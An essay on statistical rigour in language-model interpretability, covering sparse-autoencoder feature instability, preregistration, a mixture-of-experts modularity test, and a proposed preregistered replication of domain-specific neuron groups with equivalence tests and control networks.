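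The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder finds. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of features closely matched after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million, although even the smallest run reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the largest. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that another autoencoder would find the same features. A researcher who finds a module made of features should at least retrain the autoencoder and look for the module again.

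### When modules are in different places

A module made of heads or neurons clearly doesn't have to be in the same place in every model. Swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the third head in one run has no reason to correspond to the third head in another. Biderman and colleagues point out that studying a phenomenon across random seeds already treats the details of each seed as noise. For a general claim about modules, location is usually one of those details. Location matters more for editing a particular model, but then it only has to be stable within that model.

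If the claim is general, applying the same procedure to each model should give matching outcomes. Researchers would search for the arithmetic group afresh in every model, using the same kind of prompts and the same cutoff, then ablate it and test the model on held-out prompts. Ablation should harm arithmetic and spare grammar in each model, wherever the group is. The pairs of tasks that share the most neurons should also be largely the same across models, as they were in Han and colleagues' six models. If the claim is that the groups do a particular job, they should pass the same functional tests in each model, as Tigges and colleagues required of attention heads.

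Different sets of features can also function similarly without matching one by one. Ghosh and colleagues ablated the features associated with one class and checked whether the damage was mostly confined to that class. By this measure, the autoencoders trained on little data were about as selective as the one trained on 500 million tokens, though they shared few of its features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Autoencoders may divide the same small region of activation space in different ways, just as two people can describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east, the other north-east and north-west. In an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 80 had independent directions and 20 shared a two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every random start, but each of the 20 had only about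 a 25 per cent chance of reappearing. If real features behave like this, researchers should compare the regions that groups of features span as well as individual directions.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) extends this idea to whole models, and proposes that features and circuits in different runs match after a rotation of the activation space. Its evidence comes from toy models and Pythia-70M. This is plausible, but a rotation in hundreds of dimensions is flexible enough to make even unrelated sets of directions look more alike. To avoid another form of double dipping, researchers have to fit the rotation on some inputs, test the match on others, and compare the result with the match between unrelated directions.

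Each of these allowances is reasonable by itself, but researchers could combine them to excuse almost any mismatch. They need to specify what should match, and how closely, before they examine the new model, just as they do for a module's boundary.

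## What preregistration adds

Researchers who test a group of neurons on held-out prompts can still switch from accuracy to likelihood, or from zero ablation to mean ablation, if the first result is disappointing. Preregistration removes that freedom by requiring them to write down and date their hypotheses, analysis and decision rule before they see the test data. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as separating two activities that are easy to confuse, generating a hypothesis from old observations and testing a prediction on new ones.

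### Forking paths

Researchers can go wrong without meaning to cheat. In *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013), the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that even someone who runs a single analysis can have a multiple comparisons problem, if different data would have led them to run a different analysis.

Suppose a researcher expects arithmetic and grammar to use separate parts of a model. The circuits for the two tasks share few neurons, so the researcher reports separation. If they had shared many, the researcher would have noted that neurons are polysemantic, compared features instead, and reported separation if the features differed. Each step is defensible and the researcher ran only one test, but the claim had two chances to succeed. If each comparison has a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and the two are independent, the overall risk is nearly 10 per cent.

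A circuit study has far more than two paths. These are some of the choices that researchers made in the studies described so far:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Components, edges, neurons or features | 4 |
| Scoring method | Attribution patching, EAP-IG or relevance patching | 3 |
| Cutoff | Top 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent | 4 |
| Ablation | Zero, mean or resample | 3 |
| Outcome | Logit difference, accuracy or likelihood of a text | 3 |

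Multiplying these gives 432 analyses, and a choice between two acceptable rules for the final verdict would double that to 864. Some combinations make little sense, but the table also leaves out the corrupted prompts, the templates, the tasks and the baseline. In a real study, Jiang and Zhang planned a grid of four models, six interventions, seven sets of units, six ranges of layers, four tasks and three random seeds, or 12,096 cells. They ran half of these because they postponed two of the tasks.

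These analyses are strongly correlated, so 432 paths amount to far fewer than 432 independent chances of a false positive. But even ten independent chances at 5 per cent carry a 40 per cent risk of at least one. The choices also affect the results. When Han and colleagues changed the ablation in one model, the damage within formal reasoning fell by about four fifths.

A preregistered test of modularity has to specify at least the unit, the cutoff, the ablation, the outcome and the verdict. The verdict needs a numerical threshold, such as "ablating the group will harm its own task at least three times as much as any other", because almost any result could be read as consistent with "the group will be selective".

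### Six families of experts

The most relevant example is a test of the mixture-of-experts model Command A+. In each of its layers, a router picks eight of 128 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, and one more expert is always on. Cohere, which released the model in May, reports that it has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active at a time (Cohere, 2026). Modules seem likely in this design because some experts might specialise in code and others in Arabic.

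In June, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, put this to the test.

1. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much the router used each expert.
2. For maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, they picked the 16 experts with the highest "lift", which normally means those used much more on that kind of text than on text in general.
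3. They froze these six families, and the job they expected each to do, before ablating anything.
4. They ablated one family at a time by hiding its experts from the router, which then had to pick others.
5. They measured the damage, and compared it with the damage from hiding about ten random sets of 16 experts.

A family counted as a module if ablating it damaged its own kind of text by more than two standard deviations above the average damage from ablating random sets, and if the worst damage elsewhere was at most a third of the damage to its own text. "Elsewhere" meant the other languages, including English, for a language family, and the other capabilities for a capability family. Salomone and colleagues used separate runs to set the one-third ratio and the random baseline before they saw the effects of ablating the families.

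They applied these conditions in two ways. The point rule uses the point estimates. The interval rule uses the less favourable end of each 95 per cent confidence interval, so a family passes only if the lower bound on its own damage is more than three times the upper bound on the damage elsewhere. The table gives damage as the rise in loss, in nats. The language results come from Wikipedia articles, a different corpus from the one used in an earlier round of tests.

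| Family | Damage to its own text | Limit set by random experts | Worst damage elsewhere | Point rule | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Passes | Passes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Passes by 0.002 | Fails |
| Maths | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Passes | Fails |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fails by 0.009 | Fails |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fails | Fails |
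| General | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fails | Fails |

The Arabic result is strong. Removing the 16 Arabic experts cut the probability the model gave to the correct next token in Arabic to about a sixth, and the damage to English was less than a quarter as large on the log scale. Every family except general reasoning had a real effect, so the rest of the families that failed did so because their effects weren't selective enough.

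Spanish barely passed the point rule at first. Because the researchers had used a compressed version of the model, with most weights stored in four bits, they repeated the ablations at full precision. The Arabic figure was almost identical (1.81), but Spanish failed the rule by 0.015, leaving two families that pass it.

### How the verdict moved

Salomone and colleagues also scored the ablations in other ways, and the verdicts changed. Ablating Spanish looked selective on the earlier corpus, a set of short translated passages, and damaged Arabic only on Wikipedia. Ablating maths looked selective when they measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but not when they measured accuracy, which fell by 16 points on maths problems and 11 on general questions. Ablating the code family did not change how many programming problems the model solved, but it raised the loss on the text of those problems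 by 1.29 nats and on maths problems by 0.62.

A researcher free to choose the measurement after seeing the results could have reported Spanish and maths as clean modules, and the code experts as either essential or useless. The paper therefore advises testing a claimed module on a second corpus and with more than one metric.

However, the accuracy results are too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The evidence that maths is entangled with general reasoning is a drop of about four correct answers out of 25 maths problems and nine out of 80 general questions. The test of code used 60 problems and one random seed, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

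### What the plan left open

The paper's main claim is that one family in six is a robust module and that the rest mostly do not hold up under careful measurement. But the paper describes only the point rule as preregistered, and three families pass that rule. The paper does not indicate that the interval rule was part of the original plan.

This matters even though the interval rule is stricter. A stricter rule can't create a false module, but it makes a negative conclusion easier to reach, and the paper's main conclusion is negative. For maths, the low estimate of its own damage is 0.33, so the limit for damage elsewhere is a third of that, 0.11. The estimated damage elsewhere is only 0.08, but maths fails because the interval around that estimate extends past 0.11. Taking the pessimistic end of both intervals is harsher than computing one interval for the margin between them, and maths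 might have passed the milder test. Its failure shows only that selectivity isn't established, not that the module dissolves.

The list of metrics may not have been fixed in advance either. Salomone and colleagues write that they used four because the verdict turned out to depend on the measurement. That was a good decision, and they report all the results, but it means the preregistration mainly constrained the choice of experts and the ratio.

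The test has other weaknesses that no preregistration would repair:

- Each family appears to be one list of 16 expert numbers, hidden in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection with expert 30 in the next. If the real specialists in code have different numbers in different layers, the family mixes them with bystanders, and a modular model could fail.
- With only ten random draws, the limit is rough. If the effects follow a bell curve, between 4 and 5 per cent of random sets would exceed it, instead of the 2 per cent one would expect with a precise estimate. This hardly matters for Arabic, which is far above the limit.
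- As a positive control, the researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model in which earlier work had found separate experts for languages and for tasks. They found the same pattern, with an average overlap of 0.60 between two languages and 0.19 between a language and a task. But these figures describe routing. The paper gives no ablation results for Qwen3, so it doesn't establish that a real module would pass the one-third rule.
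- There was no negative control, so nobody knows how often the rule passes a group that isn't a module.

Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, while maths and code share machinery, but Chinese also has a distinctive script and clearly failed. They acknowledge that they can't explain what is special about Arabic, and they make no claim about how common modules are in other models. One success in six would be weak evidence for such a claim even if the six were a random sample.

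### Predictions that failed

A few other interpretability studies have fixed their predictions in advance. None tests modularity in quite this way, but they show what kinds of problems preregistration can reveal.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which can make a model do a task when added to its activations on a new prompt. To make one, a researcher takes the model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracts its average activations on prompts without examples. Before running any experiments, Nadaf wrote down an expected accuracy range for each of 12 tasks, then tested six models.

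| Task | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 35–55% | 82–98% |
| First letter of a word | 5–20% | 36–78% |
| Capitalising a word | 0–5% | 41–87% in Llama and Gemma, 3–9% in Mistral |
| Reversing a word | 0–8% | 3–39% |

Capitalising was a negative control, a task on which the method should have failed, but the method worked well in four of the six models. Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths, which inflates every score, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. Without the written prediction, it would have been easy to present capitalising as another success.

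Nadaf says that reversing a word did behave as predicted. This is generous, since the highest accuracy was almost five times the upper limit of the published range. A numerical prediction lets readers judge such claims for themselves.

The Mamba-2 study also had a clear failure. Jiang and Zhang predicted that the units identified by at least three of four existing measures would overlap with those identified by their own probe, with a Jaccard index above 0.4. The values were 0.07 to 0.15, not far above the 0.05 expected by chance. So the four measures mostly identify different units from the probe, although all five are meant to capture the same phenomenon.

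Three of their other findings held on Wikipedia text but not on a more varied corpus. For example, on Wikipedia, ablating the start-of-text heads in the larger Mamba-2 model harmed the prediction of line breaks about four times as much as the prediction of the first few tokens. On the second corpus, it harmed the prediction of line breaks less. The study's main point, that a nearly separate set of heads has just as large an effect, comes from an experiment that Jiang and Zhang added during revision and label as post hoc. The experiment is still good evidence, but only about one architecture, and it needs a fresh test as much as any other exploratory result.

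### Two confirmation tests

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) used a stricter design to test whether an operation that a model performs on one kind of symbol can transfer to another. In one example, the symbols were the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p. Shan measured the difference in Qwen2.5-7B's activations between "the number before 3" and "the number after 3", then added it to the activations while the model worked out the letter after "i". If the operation transfers, the model's answer should move from "j" towards "h".

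Shan fixed 36 candidates in advance by combining two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol types and six changes of operation. Each candidate had to pass independently on two sets of data, the second of which stayed locked until the results from the first were final. Five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only one passed on both.

Of the four that dropped out, two never reached the second test because the model no longer did the basic tasks accurately enough. The other two failed after correction for the 36 candidates tried, though their p-values of 0.003 and 0.011 would look convincing on their own. One of the candidates that passed only on the second set had a slightly lower p-value than the winner. It might well have become the main result in an ordinary paper, but the rule excluded it because it had failed on the first set.

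Shan then repeated the winning test with different software and got the same estimates to the last digit. That rules out some programming errors, but it is only a rerun on the same model and inputs. Shan also kept the plan in a private record instead of a public registry, so readers have to take its date on trust.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a locked test of whether a model that chooses one of two routes through a graph also represents the route it rejects. Sion trained a probe, a small model, to read a step of the rejected route from the activations of Gemma-4-31B. The probe had one attempt to beat four baselines on sealed data, and it failed. It was right on 2.0 per cent of pairs, while a baseline that used only a few features of the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5 per cent.

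The probe had already done badly in development (3.0 per cent against 15.6), so the failure was no surprise. Sion ran the planned test anyway, then looked for the cause in separate, exploratory work and found that the probe could not identify even labels stated explicitly in the prompt. The failed test therefore mostly reflects the probe's limits and provides very little evidence about the model. A positive control before the freeze would have revealed the problem and left the sealed data unused for a better tool.

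A follow-up nearly went wrong in another way because its original rule assumed that an uninformative probe would get both members of a pair right 25 per cent of the time. Simulations showed that a probe whose guesses were always opposite within a pair could reach 50 per cent by luck, and the rule would then be met every time. Sion replaced the rule before collecting the data. A preregistered rule can be wrong, and an easy way to check is to simulate it on data with no effect.

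### Objections

Preregistration may seem to mean little when the model is public, because anyone can download Command A+, try an experiment, and then register a plan they already know will work. In a drug trial, the data don't exist when the researchers register their plan. Rehearsing an experiment on a public model also takes little computing time or money. Salomone and colleagues needed less than 30 hours on one GPU, and Sion's cloud bill was about four dollars.

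A timestamp can't rule out that researchers privately ran the experiment before registering their predictions. Researchers can make this harder by naming a model that nobody has released yet, or by letting someone else choose the tasks. People who have already run the experiment tend to predict its results correctly, so the large errors in Nadaf's predictions are some evidence that they were made before seeing the results.

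If analyses are so easy to rerun, researchers could also run every reasonable one and report them all. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed this method, called multiverse analysis, in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). It suits circuit research well, and the four metrics for Command A+ are a small example. It exposes a result that depends on one lucky choice. But if a group of neurons is selective in 300 of 432 analyses, someone still has to decide whether that is enough, and which analyses were reasonable to begin with. Both decisions are open to the same bias as before, so it is best to preregister the set of analyses together with the rule for interpreting the results.

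Preregistration need not discourage exploration, because a plan determines only what a researcher may call a confirmed prediction. People find circuits by exploring, and Wang and colleagues could hardly have preregistered the backup name movers. Jiang and Zhang's most interesting experiment was also unplanned, as was Sion's diagnosis of the probe. However, a plan made too early can waste a test on a bad instrument, which is a reason to explore first.

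The complaint that thresholds are arbitrary is correct. Nothing about modules makes one third the right ratio, and the number of modules in Command A+ depends heavily on it. Recomputing the point rule from the published estimates gives these counts:

| Largest allowed damage elsewhere, as a share of the family's own | Families that pass |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 0 |
| One quarter | 2 |
| One third | 3 |
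| One half | 4 |
| Two thirds | 5 |

The threshold has to be set first, because someone who picked it after seeing the results could report any of these counts. This is also a reason to publish the ratios themselves, since "24 per cent for Arabic and 59 per cent for Chinese" is more useful than a pass and a fail.

### Evidence from other sciences

Medicine and psychology have much more experience with preregistration than neural network research does. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, reviewed large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers registered that outcome in advance, only two did. Other things also changed in that time, including the standard of ordinary care,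 so registration may explain only part of the drop.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 96 per cent of ordinary psychology articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

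For interpretability, the early review may matter as much as the promise to publish. A reviewer reading the plan could have asked Sion whether the probe can read a label in the prompt, or asked Salomone and colleagues for a negative control, while the design could still be changed.

A preregistered plan does little good unless someone checks the study against it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, compared 27 preregistered psychology studies with their plans and found only two without any deviation. Most of the others did not disclose all of their changes. Salomone and colleagues released their frozen list of experts and their ablation data, so other researchers can recompute the verdicts under any rule they prefer.

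## What a decisive replication would look like

Preregistration holds researchers to a plan, but the plan still needs a test whose results could either support or contradict the claim. Below is a proposed test of the claim that language models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Han and colleagues found this pattern in all six of their models. The proposal keeps their basic method but changes the tasks, models, controls and statistics.

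### The claim

The replication would test the claim that in dense, instruction-tuned language models of 20 to 130 billion parameters, the MLP neurons that matter most for one of the four domains matter much less for the other three. Dense models use all their weights for every token, which rules out mixture-of-experts models.

This is a claim about functional modularity, so a success would not be evidence about wiring, reuse or independence. The claim also covers only neurons. If the test fails, someone may reply that the real modules consist of attention heads or features. That could be true, but it would be a new claim that needs its own test.

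### New tasks and new models

People who haven't seen the circuit results should write the test tasks. They would receive a definition of each domain and no information about which tasks shared neurons. In the original study, Claude Opus 4.5 generated the templates for 13 of the 18 physical and social tasks, and the researchers checked them. There is no evidence that this biased the result, but templates from one source may share phrasing. Using several independent teams of writers would avoid this.

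The writers would follow two rules meant to stop a domain from being recognisable by its surface features. Every domain would have the same mix of answer formats (yes or no, the letter of an option, or a single word), so that neurons for producing numbers aren't mistaken for neurons that do arithmetic. Vocabulary typical of one domain would also appear in the others. For example, an arithmetic problem could involve counting the insults in a quarrel, and a social question could be about a shopkeeper whose till is short.

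Each domain needs 12 tasks that all the models can do. Only 29 of the original 46 tasks met the accuracy requirement in all six models, so the task writers should expect to draft about 20 per domain. Researchers would choose which tasks to keep before ablating anything.

The replication would use models from eight families other than the original four (Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1). If all eight showed the pattern, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such families with the pattern would start at 63 per cent, assuming that the eight are a fair sample.

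### What to fix beforehand

The procedure for each model would be as follows.

1. Score every MLP neuron on six of the published tasks from each domain. Six is the number of language tasks that remain after dropping two of the three that test agreement with "this" or "these".
2. Repeat the scoring on ten random samples of prompts, give each task equal weight, and keep the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest average score. These neurons form the domain's group. A neuron that qualifies for two domains goes into both groups, so sharing counts against the claim.
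3. For each group, draw 99 random groups with the same number of neurons in every layer and similar changes in activity between paired prompts.
4. Freeze all the groups, then unseal the new tasks.
5. Ablate one group at a time, and record how many of the answers that the intact model gets right it now gets wrong.

The replication uses only the published tasks to find the neurons and only the new tasks to test them. This also addresses the problem of the template shared by the original physical tasks. If the physical group consists mostly of neurons that respond to that template, ablating the group will do little harm to performance on new tasks in other formats, and the claim will rightly fail.

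Results from a recent competition give some support to averaging over samples of prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods, and filtering out components with unstable effects, worked particularly well for locating circuits. Researchers should also publish how often each chosen neuron recurs across prompts, to distinguish a stable group from a large pool in which different neurons are chosen for different prompts.

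The main ablation would set each neuron to the value it takes on the paired prompt, as in the original. Since that method misses neurons needed equally for both prompts, a separate test would use mean ablation.

A further check would use longer written answers. Han and colleagues give one example, in which the model explained how heat ages a rubber band. It made grammatical errors but got the physics right when the top 5 per cent of language neurons were set to zero, and it wrote good sentences with wrong conclusions when the physical neurons were set to zero. One example proves little, but several hundred answers with the same pattern, marked by people who don't know which neurons were off, would be strong evidence.

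### The smallest effect worth calling modular

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. For each new task, they would measure the accuracy lost when they ablate the group for that task's domain, then subtract the average loss from ablating each of the other three groups. The proposed minimum for this gap is 10 percentage points.

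The loss from the other groups must also be at most a third of the loss from the domain's own group, the ratio that Salomone and colleagues used for Command A+. The gap alone would allow a loss of 60 points from the domain's own group and 50 from the others. Third, the domain's own group must harm the domain's tasks more than any of the 99 random groups does.

The published averages give some idea of how demanding the two numerical conditions are:

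| Domain | Loss from ablating its own neurons | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons | Gap | Second loss as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 1.9 points | 30.1 points | 6% |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.4 points | 20.0 points | 2% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.2 points | 11.8 points | 26% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 3.7 points | 4.2 points | 47% |

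Formal reasoning and language pass easily, and physical reasoning barely passes. Social reasoning fails both conditions, so the four-way claim would also fail if the new results resembled the old ones. With mean ablation, no domain in Qwen2.5-32B would reach 10 points. A defender could fairly object that 0.1 per cent of the neurons is too small a group to expect such a large effect from, but they should argue for a larger group before the test.

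### Testing for absence

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent. The original study's ablation tests of social reasoning, for example, didn't settle whether there was an effect.

Equivalence testing solves this by testing whether an effect is too small to matter. In the standard version, researchers choose a margin Δ and run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is at least Δ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most −Δ. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5 per cent level, researchers conclude that the effect is smaller than Δ in either direction. They can draw the same conclusion if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval is between −Δ and Δ.

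Here only the upper limit matters, because a negative gap would count against separation as much as a gap of zero. That leaves three possible verdicts on the gap:

| 90 per cent interval for the gap | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 10 points | 14 to 26 | Large enough to call modular |
| Entirely below 10 points | −3 to 7 | Too small to call modular |
| Contains 10 points | 4 to 18 | Undecided |

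Many papers would report the last example as a success, because the interval excludes zero.

### Tasks and models as the units

Every task in this design contributes one gap per model, so there are no overlapping pairs to untangle. With *k* tasks and *m* models,

standard error = √( σₜ²/*k* + σₘ²/*m* + σᵣ²/*km* )

where σₜ is the variation between tasks, σₘ the variation between models, and σᵣ the variation peculiar to a particular task in a particular model. In the original study, the average loss within domains had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across models, so 3 is a reasonable guess for σₘ. Nobody has published comparable figures for the other two, and the calculation below assumes 10 points for each.

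With 12 tasks and eight models, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the 90 per cent interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate. That interval has about a 90 per cent chance of falling entirely above 10 points if a domain's true gap is 20, and about the same chance of falling entirely below 10 if the true gap is zero. A true gap of 11.8, the published figure for physical reasoning, would probably leave the result undecided.

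Treating the 96 combinations of task and model as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 points and intervals less than half as wide as they should be. Doubling the number of tasks would lower the correct standard error to 2.4 points, while doubling the number of models would lower it only to 3.1. Extra models would still be worth adding because they widen the range of models that the conclusion covers.

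The four-way claim passes only if all four domains pass. Shan used a similar rule, in which a candidate had to succeed on 12 comparisons and the largest of the 12 p-values served as its overall p-value. Such a rule needs no correction for multiple tests, since each added requirement makes a false pass less likely. But it reduces power. If each domain has a 90 per cent chance of passing and the results are independent, all four pass only 66 per cent of the time. A claim about a single domain, chosen because it passed, would need a correction for having tested four.

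When the model did too poorly on a candidate to test it, Shan also kept that candidate and assigned it a p-value of 1, because dropping it could have made the correction milder. Researchers should treat untestable domains the same way.

### Networks with known circuits

Before unsealing the new tasks, researchers should run the whole procedure on networks whose structure they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that builds such networks by compiling a readable program into the weights of a transformer. But these compiled networks look little like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

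In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of a transformer. During training, they swapped values from other inputs into those parts and rewarded the network when its output changed as the program's would. They also swapped values into the unassigned parts and penalised any change in the answer, because otherwise those parts could carry out some of the computation undetected. They trained the main models until they passed both checks on every validation example. The collection has 86 networks, including one that performs a simplified version of indirect object identification.

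Each of those networks performs a single task, so none can show whether a method detects separation between tasks. The proposal needs new networks, which researchers could train in a similar way. Some would use a separate circuit for each of four tasks, and others would use one circuit for all four. Networks with partly shared circuits would show how the gap changes with the degree of sharing, which would also give the 10-point threshold a firmer basis.

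The replication would also need enough control networks. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate is below 5 per cent, the researchers would need to test 59 networks with shared circuits and find no false passes. To be equally confident that the test detects separation at least 90 per cent of the time, they would need to test 29 networks with separate circuits and find no misses. Gupta and colleagues' networks usually took between one and eight hours each on a single GPU, so 88 small networks are feasible, even if four tasks take longer than one. The obvious weakness is that these networks are small. A procedure that fails on them is unfit for large ones, but success doesn't guarantee that it will work on a model with 70 billion parameters.

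### Can the search methods find a known circuit?

For most language models, researchers have to compare search methods without knowing the true circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) provides a benchmark for this, with four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and learned masks were best at locating circuits. In a separate comparison of methods for locating the variables a model uses, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which gives some support for using neurons in the proposed test.

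The circuit contest scores methods by faithfulness, which can mislead. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and counted how often the one with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new prompts. They used ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks with published circuits. On the language-model tasks, with resample ablation, the better-scoring circuit did worse on this test in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs of automatically discovered circuits, depending on the search method.

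Most of those mistakes were small. The worse circuit reproduced only one or two percentage points fewer answers on average, and with 100 test prompts, some of the reversals may be noise. Zero ablation did much worse. In one InterpBench network, it gave the wrong order in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher was 61 points worse on average.

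Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to how researchers isolate a circuit. Replacing everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so the score partly measures how well the circuit performs on unusual inputs. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score switched to favouring the better circuit in 96. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which makes success more likely, although the same restoration had to work on new prompts. The proposed test largely avoids this problem because it ablates 0.1 per cent of the neurons and leaves the rest of the network running.

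In another InterpBench network, circuits found by plain edge attribution patching reproduced 26 per cent of the model's answers on average, while those found by EAP-IG reproduced all of them. Gupta and colleagues had also found that EAP-IG performed well and the plain version poorly. These results are a good reason to score neurons with integrated gradients in the proposed test and to report the original's plain attribution patching as a secondary analysis. However, Geng and colleagues judged circuits by their answers, and a circuit can give the right answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

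### Random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions because their analysis didn't correct for the number of places they had looked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy cases, but it can leave effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those in a random network.

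For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so its features can be easy to explain. The random copies' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of the trained models were less tied to single tokens.

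Nobody has shown that neuron overlap has the same weakness. Han and colleagues report no random-weight control, and GPT-2 can't serve as one because it is a trained model. The proposed control randomises each model's weights but keeps their average size and spread. It also keeps the trained word embeddings, so words with similar meanings still start from similar vectors. If tasks in the same domain share more top neurons than tasks in different domains even in these copies, that part of the overlap comes from the wording, not from anything the model learned to compute.

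Sham domains can serve as a control for the ablations. Researchers would sort the published tasks into four made-up domains, each mixing language, formal, physical and social tasks, then find groups of neurons for these domains and ablate them. If the sham domains pass, something other than the four real domains is producing the result. Random copies wouldn't work here, because a network that answers at random has no accuracy to lose.

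### How far a result should move a reader

Readers will have different opinions of the claim before such a test, and a likelihood ratio shows how far the result should shift each opinion. The ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A reader can multiply their odds for the claim before the test by this ratio to get their odds after it.

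In this example, a test of one domain has 90 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. An undecided result counts as a failure, to keep the arithmetic simple.

- A pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18.
- A failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.1.

Suppose flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 40 per cent, as ten independent chances at 5 per cent each would. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. The table shows the effect on three readers.

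| Belief before the test | After a strict pass | After a strict failure | After a flexible pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 3% | 36% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 69% |
| 80% | 99% | 30% | 90% |

The sceptic in the top row should accept the claim after a strict pass but still doubt it after a flexible one. Three flexible passes in a row would multiply the odds by only 11 even if the studies were independent, and studies that share tasks and methods are not.

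These figures assume the error rates are known. But a bug or an unsuspected confound can make a test pass whether or not the claim is true, and no significance level protects against that. The control networks matter as much to the ratio of 18 as the statistics do, because they are the only direct measurement of how often the procedure goes wrong.

### What each outcome would support

The researchers should register the interpretation of each result along with the plan. Several of these outcomes could occur together.

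| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| All four domains pass with both kinds of ablation, and no family shows a gap that is too small | Dense models of this size generally use separate neurons for the four domains |
| All four pass when neurons take their values from the paired prompt, but not with mean ablation | Separate neurons help to decide between answers, but the models can largely manage without them |
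| Language and formal reasoning pass, physical reasoning is undecided, and the gap for social reasoning is too small | Language and formal reasoning each have separate neurons, but the four-way division does not hold |
| The groups damage the published tasks selectively, but not the new ones | The neurons are specific to the original tasks or their wording, not to the domains |
| Some families pass, and others show gaps that are too small | Separation depends on how developers build and train a model, and an average over models would mislead |
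| The gap is above 10 points, but the other groups do more than a third as much damage | The neurons matter more for their own domain, but are too widely shared to count as a module |
| A domain passes, but few of its neurons recur from prompt to prompt | The domain draws on a pool of specialised neurons, not on one compact group |
| All four gaps are too small | Neurons in groups of this size are not separate by domain; heads, features and larger groups remain untested |
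| Most intervals contain 10 points | No conclusion, except that the test needs more tasks |
| The sham domains or the networks with shared circuits also pass | No conclusion about language models, because the test can't tell separation from its absence |
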